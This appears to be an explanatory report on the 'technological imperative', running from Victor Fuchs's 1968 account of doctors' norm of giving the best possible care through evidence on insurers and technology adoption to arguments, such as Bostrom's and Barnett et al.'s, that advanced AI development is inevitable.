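# The technological imperative: from Victor Fuchs's health economics to the claim that advanced AI is inevitable

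## What Victor Fuchs meant by the "technologic imperative"

The phrase "technological imperative" covers two different claims. The first, which this report calls the medical norm, is that doctors should give the best care that is technically possible, whatever it costs. The second, the inevitability claim, is that if people can build a technology, someone will sooner or later build it and use it. People now often use this second claim to argue that nobody can stop advanced AI. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the other.

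Victor Fuchs (1968) proposed the medical norm in *The Growing Demand for Medical Care* to account for a rise in American health spending that he could not otherwise explain. The article, published in the New England Journal of Medicine that July, reworked a speech from March. Fuchs was then at the National Bureau of Economic Research in New York and later moved to Stanford. Few economists worked on health at the time. In the early 1960s he had commissioned Kenneth Arrow's study of the economics of American health care, which many people consider the start of the field, according to Stanford's *Victor Fuchs, Pioneer of Health Care Economics, Has Died*.

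### The number he wanted to explain

Fuchs was writing for doctors, so he began by defining "demand", which to an economist means willingness and ability to pay. He distinguished it from "need", a word he thought too loose for analysis because it can cover anything from an emergency operation to the removal of blackheads. Nobody can observe demand directly, since statistics record spending, which also depends on supply. Fuchs therefore took the growth in spending and subtracted what prices, population and income could account for, which left a remainder called the residual.

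| Average change per year (%) | 1947–67 | 1947–57 | 1957–67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on medical care | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Rise in medical prices | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Population growth | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Growth of real income per head | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Care forgone because its relative price rose | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Residual | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Spending is price times population times care per head, so the growth rates of these three roughly add up to the growth rate of spending. The income line is based on the assumption that people buy more care in proportion to their income. The small negative line is Fuchs's own estimate of the effect of price. Medical prices had risen 1.7 per cent a year faster than other prices, which should have led people to buy less care, but most studies found that patients respond very little to price. Ageing played no part, because the number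 of schoolchildren, who use little care, had grown along with the number of people over 65, who use a lot.

For the first decade the residual is 0.2 points, which Fuchs regarded as within the margin of error. For the second decade it is one point a year, which he explained by the "technologic imperative".

The residual depends heavily on how much demand for care is assumed to rise with income. If a 1 per cent rise in income raises demand by only half a per cent, the residual is about 2.25 points for 1957–67 and 1.2 for the earlier decade. Morris Silver, in a study that Fuchs included in *Essays in the Economics of Health and Medical Care* (1972), put the response at 1.2 per cent, which would cut the later residual to half a point and make the earlier one slightly negative. The level of the residual is therefore uncertain by a couple of points. Fuchs's argument depended on its increase from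 one decade to the next, which is 0.7 to 1.05 points under these assumptions.

The price figure is also unreliable. The economist Anne Scitovsky had measured the cost of whole episodes of treatment at a Palo Alto clinic for five common conditions, including appendicitis, childbirth and breast cancer. Between 1951 and 1965 the median cost rose 87 per cent, while the official medical price index rose 57 per cent. Fuchs reported three reasons for the gap. The index had long left out items such as laboratory tests and X-rays, whose prices had risen fastest. Doctors were also giving fewer discounts from their customary fees. These two reasons mean that true prices rose faster than the index, which would shrink the residual. The third reason was that doctors were ordering more tests and using more specialists for the same illness, which is the behaviour Fuchs was trying to explain.

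### How the norm raises spending

In most markets the buyer decides how much to buy. Patients mostly cannot, so they rely on a doctor, who recommends the hospital stay, prescribes the drugs, orders the tests and says when to come back. The doctor both supplies the care and advises the patient on how much of it to buy.

Fuchs said that training and tradition both teach doctors to advise the best care they can provide, and that "the only legitimate and explicitly recognized constraint is the state of the art". Doctors also put so much effort into keeping up with new developments that they have little attention left for costs. They want to look up to date, and they fear a malpractice suit if a case goes badly. When a somewhat better and much more expensive procedure arrives, doctors therefore tend to favor it, and patients usually agree.

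Fuchs thought greed had little to do with the technologic imperative. If doctors were colluding to profit, as their harshest critics claimed, they would simply have charged far more than they did.

Economists object to this rule because it ignores marginal cost. Marginal benefit is the extra good that one more unit of something does, such as one more test or day in hospital, and marginal cost is the value of the extra resources that unit uses. A sensible buyer stops when marginal benefit has fallen to marginal cost, but a doctor who follows the medical norm continues until marginal benefit has fallen to zero.

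In a 1972 conference paper, *Health Care and the United States Economic System*, Fuchs drew this as a curve of health against resources. The curve climbs, flattens out and may eventually turn down. Medicine's "optimal care" is the top of the curve, where more care would no longer improve health. The social optimum is lower, where the next small gain in health is worth what it costs. The point with the most benefit per dollar is lower still, and Fuchs warned against stopping there too, because additional care would still be worth more than its cost. He thought American policy tended to swing between the top of the curve and the lowest of these three points, with cuts made during bouts of alarm about costs.

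The same paper gives a good example of care near the top of the curve. A British team compared hernia patients who went home one day after surgery with patients who stayed for six days, and found no measurable benefit from the extra five.

### Car makers, dentists and generals

Fuchs thought medicine was nearly alone in following the technologic imperative. Car makers weigh each improvement's value to customers against its cost, rather than building the best car that engineering allows. They would go out of business if they didn't. Parents know that their children could have a better education, but decline to pay for it. Dentists often describe several treatments that differ in durability, looks and price, and let the patient choose.

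Dentists are the most telling case because they too are health professionals with technical training. But in a June 1967 talk, later printed as *The Basic Forces Influencing Costs of Medical Care* (1972), Fuchs had pointed out that insurance played a very small role in dentistry. He offered this as a possible reason why dental spending had grown more slowly than spending on physicians. A dentist whose patient is paying has good reason to discuss the price, so the contrast between dentists and doctors may owe as much to who pays as to what dental schools teach.

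Fuchs wrote that the only other technologists with comparable control over demand were the military in a total war. A nation fighting for survival has one goal, so the remaining questions are technical. When there are several goals, the problem becomes economic, because resources spent on one are unavailable for the others. Americans had other goals besides health. Fuchs accepted that technical considerations should dominate where life was at stake, but a large part of the $50 billion the country had spent on health the year before had nothing to do with life or death.

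Fuchs acknowledged that doctors do not always act on the norm. In practice, he wrote, the situation is "not so extreme". Sometimes the new treatment is cheaper, so no conflict arises. Sometimes the doctor has not heard of it or does not feel competent to use it, or the hospital lacks the equipment. Some doctors consider what a patient can afford, and some patients object to the bill. Some tests serve teaching or research more than the patient. The medical norm describes what doctors aim for and feel they ought to do, so it is consistent with many feasible treatments going unused.

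In his remedy, Fuchs also assumed that the norm could change. He argued that much of the preference for elaborate procedures exists because medical knowledge has grown too little. Doctors may believe that one procedure is better than another without knowing how much better, and nobody can compare marginal benefit with marginal cost without that number. So he wanted research on how much the results of alternative treatments differ. He also wanted everyone to belong to a health plan, with federal subsidies for poorer families and a choice of plans where practicable. The plans would employ people able to judge cost and quality, and would contract with doctors and hospitals on their members' behalf, so that doctors would deal with an informed buyer.

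Fuchs did predict in the article that a change was inevitable, but his prediction differs from the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. He told doctors that technology, economic pressure and changing attitudes would "inevitably carry the day" against their resistance to reforming how medicine was organised and paid for.

### Why the residual rose

The argument does not explain why the residual rose from 0.2 to 1.0. If medical schools had long taught doctors to do everything possible, that norm applied in 1950 as much as in 1960, and Fuchs offered no evidence that it had grown stronger. Some other change must have raised the residual. Fuchs's 1967 talk, which does not use the term "technologic imperative", contains two good candidates for that change.

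One is the supply of treatments. Fuchs said in that talk that kidney dialysis and open-heart surgery treated conditions that doctors previously could not treat at all, and that they undoubtedly caused some of the growth in spending. This fits the norm well, because following a rule of doing everything possible costs more as more becomes possible, even if the rule doesn't change.

The other is insurance. The 1967 talk lists the growth of insurance and other third-party payment among the main causes of rising costs, but the 1968 table has no line for it, so any effect insurance had on demand is included in the residual. The effect could be large. In a later lecture, *Economics, Health, and Post-Industrial Society* (1979), Fuchs worked through a hypothetical case in which government intervention halves the total price that patients face. With a moderate response to price, they use two-fifths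 more care. Spread over twenty years, that would be about 1.7 per cent a year, nearly three times the residual for 1947–67, so even a much smaller fall in price would account for the whole residual.

Kong-Kyun Ro found direct evidence that payment mattered in a study of 9,000 patients from 22 Pittsburgh-area hospitals, which Fuchs published in his 1972 collection. After adjustment for diagnosis, patients who paid their own bills had the shortest stays and the smallest bills, patients whose bills the government paid had the longest and largest, and insured patients came in between. Patients were not randomly assigned to payers, so differences in how sick they were may explain part of this pattern. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if doctors consider only the state of the art, and Fuchs took the study to suggest that technological considerations do not entirely govern hospital use.

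The 1968 argument is easiest to defend if the norm is treated as a secondary part of the explanation for growth in spending. The available treatments and insurance money changed over the period, and the norm helps to explain why doctors so readily turned both into spending. Economists later tried to measure directly how much of the growth was due to technology.

### How Fuchs restated the idea, and then doubted it

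Fuchs had already expressed the thought behind the term in 1967, when he suggested that many expensive procedures in "best practice" medicine might not be worth the money because their marginal contribution was small. In 1968 he added a reason why doctors would use them anyway.

By 1972 Fuchs had added the financing of health care to his definition. He wrote in the conference paper that the imperative produces the attitude that "if something can be done it should be done". Training instils it, and financing reinforces it, because insurers and government programmes gave doctors and hospitals no reason to weigh benefits against costs. His wording is close to the general slogan about technology, but he used "should" and was criticising medical decision-makers for holding this attitude.

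Fuchs's book for general readers, *Who Shall Live?* (1974), which Stanford says has never gone out of print, defines the imperative slightly differently. It says physicians want to do everything they have learned to do, "regardless of the benefit cost ratio", as quoted in *The Technological Imperative Versus Cost Containment* (1993) on the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site. The limit in this definition is the physician's own training, whereas in the 1968 definition it was the state of the art. The book also describes a wider "monotechnic" outlook, common among engineers as well as physicians, in which they lose sight of how many other things people want. Fuchs found it understandable that an engineer wants to build the best bridge, but he considered this a poor guide to social policy.

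Five years later, in the 1979 lecture, Fuchs recalled his 1968 term but was less sure that doctors' habits were the explanation. He set out another account, based on what patients want. People will pay far more for a small improvement in their chance of survival when death is close than when it is remote. Without being irrational, they might refuse to pay for a prevention programme that costs $500,000 per life saved when they are well, then willingly pay for a cancer treatment that costs $1 million per life saved when they are ill. Doctors who favour heroic treatment may therefore be giving patients what they want. This account works for life-threatening illness, but it does much less to explain the extra tests and specialists that Scitovsky found in the treatment of ordinary complaints, where the 1968 account still looks better.

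Fuchs concluded from the cancer example that society could be better off not funding research into the expensive treatment, even though patients would certainly use it once it was available. Without the treatment, people might make more use of prevention. On this view, the inevitability claim is right that a treatment will be used once it exists, but wrong about its development, which remains a choice.

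## Does medicine use every technology it has?

In 1979 Fuchs assumed that patients would use an expensive cancer treatment once it existed. Doctors do use much of the technology available to them. One explanation is the medical norm, which makes them feel they ought to. Another is that they respond to how insurers pay them, what their patients have to pay and which machines their hospital owns. It matters which explanation accounts for more of this use, because payment rules are easier to change than a profession's sense of duty.

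For most of the post-war period in the United States, duty and financial incentives both encouraged doctors to use more technology. Insurance covered most of the bill and doctors earned more by doing more, so either motive explains heavy use of technology equally well. The useful evidence comes from cases where duty and financial incentives favored different choices.

### A rule for when a doctor treats

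The Harvard economists Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, put both explanations into one decision rule. A doctor uses a treatment if

γB + (1 − γ)(π − λ) > 0

B is the patient's benefit minus side effects and out-of-pocket costs. π is the doctor's profit. λ is the trouble of meeting insurers' requirements, such as requesting approval in advance. γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight the doctor gives to the patient's interests relative to their own.

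The full cost of the treatment affects the decision only through the patient's share of the bill, the doctor's profit and the insurer's paperwork. If the doctor cares only about the patient (γ = 1) and the patient pays nothing, none of these matter, and the doctor follows the medical norm of treating whenever there is any net benefit. If the doctor gives the patient's interests no weight (γ = 0), the doctor treats whenever the profit is worth the paperwork.

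Suppose a test costs $2,000 and would give an insured patient, who pays nothing, $300 worth of benefit. A doctor who follows the norm orders the test because $300 is more than zero. Ordering it fails a cost-benefit analysis, since society spends $2,000 to gain $300. A doctor who weighs the patient's interests and their own equally (γ = 0.5) and earns $200 from the test also orders it, so an observer who saw only the orders could not tell the two doctors apart.

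The two doctors respond differently when the insurer resists paying. If the approval forms are more than $500 worth of trouble, the second doctor gives up, while the first fills them in anyway. But if the insurer refuses to pay, the patient faces the whole $2,000 and the net benefit falls to minus $1,700, so even the first doctor, who follows the norm, advises against the test. An insurer can therefore stop a treatment without changing what doctors believe they owe their patients.

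### Why a residual is weak evidence of a norm

Many experts think technology is the main reason health spending has grown. For *Economics, Values, and Health Care Reform* (1996), Fuchs asked three groups whether technological change was the main cause of health care's rising share of GDP. He found that 81 per cent of health economists and 68 per cent of doctors agreed, but only 37 per cent of economic theorists did. The question was about technology in general, so the answers don't explain why doctors use it.

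In *Income, Insurance, and Technology* (2009), Sheila Smith, Joseph Newhouse and Mark Freeland estimated that technology accounted for 27 to 48 per cent of the growth in American health spending since 1960. They used a more elaborate version of Fuchs's 1968 method and also subtracted the effect of insurance.

Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler (2022), in *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed*, extended the exercise to twenty rich countries from 1970 to 2019 and acknowledged that the residual includes more than technology. They measured insurance by the average share of spending that patients pay themselves, so any other change in coverage, including insurers' limits on new treatments, counts as technology. They also had to impute American medical prices before 1996, because the official index was too flawed to use, and had no consistent medical price series for the other countries.

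Even a perfectly measured residual would be weak evidence for or against a norm, because it would show how much new treatments add to spending but not why doctors use them. A scan adds the same amount whether the doctor orders it for the fee or out of duty.

The residual has also shrunk. Between 1970 and 2019, American health spending grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than GDP. Smith and colleagues estimate that technology's contribution weakened after 2009, which would lower the growth of health spending by 0.8 percentage points if the change lasts. They suggest that more innovations now save money. If the residual instead measured doctors' sense of duty, that sense would have had to fade in many countries at around the same time, which seems much less likely.

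### How a treatment becomes a duty

Better evidence for the norm comes from doctors who had no direct financial stake in what they prescribed. *The Technological Imperative in Medical Practice* (Koenig, 1988) is an anthropological study of therapeutic plasma exchange in twelve treatment units in the United States and Britain. Koenig watched treatments and interviewed 25 doctors, along with patients, nurses and equipment makers.

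In plasma exchange, a machine draws the patient's blood, spins it to separate the plasma (the liquid part), and returns the blood cells with replacement plasma. Doctors used it mainly for autoimmune diseases such as myasthenia gravis, in which antibodies in the plasma block signals from nerves to muscles. The exchange removes those antibodies but doesn't stop the body from making more. It also removes useful proteins and carries risks of bleeding and infection. Each session cost an estimated $400 to $1,500, and patients often needed many.

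Use of the procedure grew rapidly before anyone had established how well it worked. Market researchers and an industry source estimated that American doctors performed it about 5,000 times in 1977 and 40,000 times in 1980. These figures are rough. A reporting scheme counted only about 21,000 procedures in 1980, which Koenig thought was too low, and another firm estimated as many as 70,000. Doctors tried the procedure on at least forty conditions.

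Koenig traced this growth to several pressures. Patients were desperate and had few alternatives, doctors wanted to do research, and manufacturers supplied technical help and spread the news. She was most interested in how the procedure gradually came to feel like routine care instead of an experiment as hospital staff got used to the machine. Once doctors saw it as the standard treatment, they felt a moral duty to offer it. Fuchs had attributed the norm largely to medical training, but on Koenig's account, doctors also acquire the duty one treatment at a time, through ordinary work on the ward.

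English doctors did not profit directly from the procedure, yet they were among its first users, so profit cannot be the whole explanation. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the norm either, because English doctors could still win prestige and publish research. Koenig also picked a technology that was already spreading fast, so her study can't show how often new treatments fail to catch on.

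Earlier in her career, as an intensive-care nurse, Koenig watched doctors go beyond the medical norm by persisting with a new dialysis machine that kept malfunctioning, although staff could do the same procedure by hand more easily and safely. These doctors seem to have wanted the newest machine even when it gave worse care, whereas Fuchs's doctors wanted to give the best care possible.

### When insurers push back

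Doctors' use of technology varies with the type of insurance common in their area, which suggests that the norm alone doesn't decide what they use. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Baker, 2000) compared the use of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) across American markets with different shares held by health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that control costs by managing the care they cover. Where HMOs gained more of the market, hospitals acquired scanners more slowly between 1983 and 1993. By the mid to late 1990s, these areas had substantially fewer scanners, and doctors there used MRI markedly less.

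HMOs did not enter markets at random, so other differences between cities may explain part of this. Still, it seems unlikely that doctors had a weaker sense of duty wherever HMOs were strong.

Slower adoption isn't always bad for patients. Baker and Phibbs (2002), in *Managed Care, Technology Adoption, and Health Care*, found that managed care also slowed the adoption of neonatal intensive care, but mainly in mid-level units rather than the most advanced ones. Seriously ill newborns do better in the advanced units and seem more likely to be treated there when there are fewer mid-level units, so the slowdown may have helped some babies.

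The cleanest evidence is on prior authorization, where an insurer will pay for a drug only if the doctor first applies and explains why the patient needs it. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied low-income patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The government assigns many of these patients to a drug plan at random, and 91 per cent of those in the study stayed in their assigned plan. Some plans required authorization for a given drug and others covered it without authorization. The patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs under any plan, so price differences do not distort the comparison.

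Requiring authorization for a drug cut its use by 26.9 per cent and spending on it by 21.9 per cent. Brot and colleagues calculate that a charge of $441 per prescription would have reduced demand by about as much. About half of the patients who went without the drug got a related one instead, and the other half got none. The restrictions saved about $96 per patient per year in drug spending and added an estimated $10 in paperwork costs. The estimates of their effect on health are too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or real improvement.

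Because these patients were assigned to plans at random, differences in doctors' values cannot explain the result. Insurers' paperwork requirements changed what patients received, but nearly three-quarters of the use continued despite them. Some of it probably continued because doctors insisted on what they thought was right, and some probably because patients easily met the insurer's criteria. The study can't separate these two explanations.

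### The slowdown after 2010

A much larger change in American medicine is that health spending has grown more slowly than forecast, which seems at first to refute the norm. Spending was 17.2 per cent of GDP in 2010, and government forecasts, extended to 2024, implied that it would reach 21.2 per cent. It was 18.0 per cent in 2024, a difference of $977 billion in that year alone. Cutler and Klarnet break down the difference as follows.

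| Cause | Share of the gap (%) | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Slower price growth | 24 | Prices rose at about the rate of inflation, rather than 1–2 points faster |
| Cost-saving technology | 21 | Surgery without an overnight stay (9); drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes (3) |
| Lower demand | 10–27 | Slower growth in scans; insurers' restrictions (up to 8), higher charges to patients (up to 5), new ways of paying doctors (up to 4) |
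| Healthier population | 7 | Fewer emergency admissions; fewer births |
| Cheaper supply over time | 6 | Expired drug patents; cheaper imaging |
| Unexplained | 15–32 | |

Most of this reduction in spending has no bearing on the norm of giving the best care available. Hip and knee replacement used to involve an incision of 10 to 12 inches and, in the early 2000s, about five days in hospital. Surgeons now work through several small incisions, and by 2024 more than three-quarters of these patients had the operation without being admitted. Outpatient surgery costs roughly 40 per cent less than inpatient surgery. A surgeon who switches to the new method is still giving the best care available, but at a lower cost. Expired patents and lower prices likewise reduce spending without depriving anyone of treatment.

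Only the "lower demand" row really tests the norm, and its numbers are the least certain. Cutler and Klarnet got the 8 per cent for insurers' restrictions by assuming that the 22 per cent fall in spending on restricted drugs also applied to doctors' services. They are also unsure how much these savings overlap with others in the table, which is why the range is wide.

In the early 2000s, the number of scans per 1,000 Medicare patients rose by about 80 a year, but between 2006 and 2008 that growth slowed sharply. Part of the reason may be that doctors came to see many scans as harmful, because of the radiation or because harmless findings led to more tests. Even a doctor who follows the norm would stop ordering scans that do more harm than good. But doctors in other rich countries could read the same research, and scanning there showed no such slowdown. This suggests American causes, such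 as insurers' approval rules, higher charges to patients and cuts in what Medicare paid for each scan.

Medicine does not always switch to the newest treatment, and cholesterol drugs are a simpler example of this. PCSK9 inhibitors, a new class of these drugs, did not replace older ones that were effective and cheaper.

Doctors also abandon technologies they have adopted. Skinner (2026), in *Comments on* Cutler and Klarnet's paper, attributes the jump in spending in the 2000s to technologies that doctors took up quickly and then "de-adopted" in the 2010s. The examples are implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, and surgery to clear the arteries in the neck. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a claim that medicine keeps using whatever it has. It fits better with the norm, which gives doctors no reason to continue a treatment once they think it does no good.

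Skinner also warns that the size of the saving depends on the long-run trend one assumes spending would otherwise have followed. The slowdown may not last, since spending growth picked up again in 2023 and 2024 and continued into 2025. Managed care also held health spending growth to the rate of GDP growth from 1993 to 2000, mostly by bargaining down prices, but spending rebounded after insurers loosened their restrictions on which doctors and hospitals patients could use. Insurers have to keep restraining spending for the savings to last, despite resistance from patients and doctors.

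The evidence supports a modest version of the medical norm. Doctors seem to feel obliged to offer whatever counts as standard care, and Koenig's English doctors felt this without being paid to offer it. But insurers and hospitals strongly influence whether doctors can act on that feeling.

### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Hofmann (2002), in *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?*, found many descriptions and explanations of the technological imperative in writing on health care. Hofmann thought only some of them matter, including the idea that technology reduces people's responsibility for what they do.

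Hofmann rejected this, arguing that no imperative frees people from responsibility for what they do with technology in health care. Suppose a doctor orders a scan because the hospital has a scanner and her colleagues expect her to use it. The hospital chose to buy the scanner, an insurer agreed to pay for the scans, and a professional body may have written the guideline her colleagues follow. Hofmann listed the decisions for which people remain responsible, from developing and advertising a technology to using it and getting rid of it.

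People can be responsible for their decisions even when they are under strong pressure. An individual doctor who withholds standard care may face an angry patient or a lawsuit, but the MRI and prior authorization studies show that insurers and hospitals are much freer to decide against such care.

Hofmann also argued that more technical options bring more responsibility, above all to assess technologies properly. Hardly anyone properly assessed plasma exchange in time, and its use in America grew about eightfold in three years while doctors still did not know how well it worked.

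## The case that feasible technology gets built, advanced AI included

American insurers can require doctors to get permission before prescribing a drug, and when they do, patients get less of it. People who think advanced AI is inevitable believe nobody has this kind of power over the most important technologies, because if one company or country refuses to build them, others will go ahead.

The broad claim that feasible technology gets built was already in circulation when Fuchs published his article in 1968, so it did not begin as an extension of his medical norm, though both are called the "technological imperative". Most of the writers who made the broad claim known were attacking it.

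### Critics of a slogan

In a speech at a teach-in in Toronto in October 1965, the Canadian philosopher George Grant described a belief that anything possible must be done, and "surely will be done". His example was the space race. A leader of the American programme had said that since people could not change the environment of space, they would have to change man, by producing beings with partly electronic organs. Grant complained that people no longer asked whether technology served any human good.

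McLuhan's New Sciences' *If it can be done, it must be done* traces the phrase to Grant and to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, without settling which of them used it first. During television coverage of the Moon landing in July 1969, the journalist Bill Moyers attributed to McLuhan the view that "if something can be done it will be done". But McLuhan did not think people were helpless. "We can, if we choose, think things out before we put them out," he wrote in 1964, and in 1970 he made a documentary against a planned expressway. In 1974 he used the term "technological imperative" to describe an assumption behind the ordinary attitude to innovation.

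In May 1960 the French politician Jacques Soustelle said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought, disapprovingly, that this remark summed up how all technology develops.

Hasan Ozbekhan's *The Triumph of Technology* (1967) is subtitled "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", which reverses the familiar ethical principle that people are only obliged to do what they can do. Ozbekhan wanted planners to decide first what was worth doing, and to judge what was feasible in that light. Fuchs made a similar complaint about medicine a year later.

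### Ought, must and will

These writers used similar words for three different ideas. One is that people ought to do whatever is possible, which is how Fuchs described doctors' attitude to treatment. Another is that they must do it, because some larger system will not work otherwise. The third, the inevitability claim, is that someone will do it, whether or not anyone ought to.

The political theorist Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that the "must" in the technological imperative comes from the needs that technologies create. A machine works only if people arrange its surroundings to suit it. A car, for example, needs factories, mechanics, fuel and roads. A new technique can also create a shortage. There was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. Needs like these can multiply for decades. In the industrial revolution, textile machines created a demand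 for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines needed iron, making iron took more coal, and the need to move all these goods encouraged people to build railways and steamships.

All of this depends on an earlier choice. If people have chosen to rely on electricity for the basic activities of life, they must build enough power plants, and anyone who objects seems malicious, stupid or mad. Winner did not claim that they had to choose electricity, but he thought such choices are often blind, because people may not learn what a technology requires until they have committed to it. His argument helps explain why societies struggle to give up a technology they have organised themselves around, but it is much weaker evidence that they had to adopt it.

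### From a doctor's duty to a prediction

A duty alone doesn't predict what people will do. Fuchs's norm leads to "it will be done" only if the people who feel the duty control demand, someone pays, and nobody else can refuse. American medicine came close to meeting these conditions in the 1960s, but no longer did once insurers began to refuse.

Even when all the conditions hold, the prediction covers only treatments that already exist. The claim that advanced AI is inevitable also covers its development, so it needs a reason why nobody can stop people from inventing it.

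Supporters of the claim that feasible technology gets built usually argue from competition. Fuchs, by contrast, thought competition kept car makers from building everything that engineering allows. Both views can be right, because competition rewards a technology when it is worth more to its users than it costs. The argument from competition therefore covers, at most, technologies that give their owners an advantage over rivals, not everything people can build. A doctor who orders a nearly useless scan for an insured patient isn't good evidence for the argument either, because no rival is forcing the doctor to order it.

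### Inventions made twice

The history of invention suggests that a few exceptional people usually can't prevent an invention by declining to make it, because others would invent it anyway. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives several examples of people inventing the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain the next month. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones, with Bell's the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

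The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought it was normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. The usual reason given for repeated discovery is that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody can make a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses, but once the lenses exist, many people can try.

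Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact often develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, dyed cotton clothing, tax officials and standing armies. These similarities are decent evidence that some solutions are much better than others, but poor evidence about timing, since only the Spanish had ships that could cross the Atlantic.

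The double inventions show that individual inventors are usually replaceable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult. They are weaker evidence about whether a whole society can decline a technology, because in each case at least two people were trying to make the invention and there is no sign that anyone was trying to stop them. The sample is also biased, because historians can count inventions that people made twice more easily than feasible ones that nobody made.

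Fewer people can attempt expensive projects. By 1939, researchers in several countries had made about equal progress in atomic research, but invasion, defeat or a lack of materials held most of them back, and only the United States built a bomb during the war. Large AI models are also expensive. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 soon after, in 2022, but training it required a company willing to spend the money.

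### Why rivals might have no choice

Competition could explain why people adopt a technology they would rather leave alone. Suppose a new machine or weapon gives its owner a large advantage. Once one state has it, the others can copy it or fall behind, and those that fall behind lose trade, influence or even wars. After this has happened many times, most of the powerful states will be ones that adopted such technologies. That would be true even if no state felt a duty to use them and all would have preferred a world without them.

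This mechanism, called military–economic adaptationism, gives technological determinism a plausible basis. Citing the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum matters more. Competition supports only the weak form, because it leaves much room for choice in the short run. A firm can drop a product this year, and a country may hold out for decades. The pressure is easier to see over longer periods and across many rivals.

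States get most of their technology from abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up its adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they fear attack or coercion. If so, rivalry helps technology spread, but it does not follow that holding out is impossible. A state that adopts a technology sooner because of its rivals might have been able to do without it.

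John von Neumann, a mathematician and then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in his essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (Fortune, June 1955) that bans on dangerous technologies would fail because of competition. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate for long. Governments had tried to keep military science secret while leaving other science open, and had succeeded for perhaps five years. Since harmful techniques could have military uses, anyone who broke a ban would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so a ban would need worldwide enforcement. Von Neumann thought that if an authority capable of this ever existed, countries would already have resolved the conflicts that made the ban necessary.

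The reason he considered most important was that prohibiting invention went against the whole outlook of the industrial age. He thought people would accept a ban only after the disasters they feared had already happened.

Rivalry between states is closer to Fuchs's one exception, the military in a total war, than to his account of doctors. A government that believes a rival's technology threatens its survival may also stop asking what else the money could buy.

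Von Neumann's forecasts, however, are a reason for caution. In 1955 he expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades, on a scale that was hard to imagine at the time, and thought energy might be free by then. Neither has happened. Climate control may have been harder or less attractive than he expected. To call a technology inevitable, someone has to be right that it is feasible and worth having, and von Neumann, despite his expertise, was wrong about at least the timing.

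### Bostrom's more careful version

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a version of the inevitability claim called the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide.

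Bostrom argues that neglect only delays a capability. If funders ignore one line of research, people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The second possibility seriously complicates any attempt to hold back a technology permanently. Many companies may later be able to afford a project that only a few governments can afford today, so a ban would have to restrain more and more people.

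The conjecture is still much weaker than "if it can be done, it will be done". It concerns capabilities, such as being able to cure a disease, and does not require anyone to build every machine that could provide them. It also sets no date. Bostrom wrote that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all. He thought the results could depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, and on people's choices. He allowed that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, at another time, or never.

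EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, omits the qualifiers "important" and "basic". It describes the conjecture as covering all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which turns a claim about major capabilities into one about every possible capability, however minor.

Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, for example because of permanent restraint, even though research in general continued. Restraint so far cannot refute the conjecture, because a supporter can always reply that the technology will come later. For the same reason, the conjecture is little help to a government deciding what to allow in the next twenty years.

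### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues make a much bolder claim than Bostrom, who left the order of development open. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom.

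The three authors work at Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about the automation they call inevitable, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They stand to gain if readers agree, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make any of its premises false.

Their central premise is that societies cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They argue that restrictions on nuclear power are consistent with this, because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

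They also describe three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

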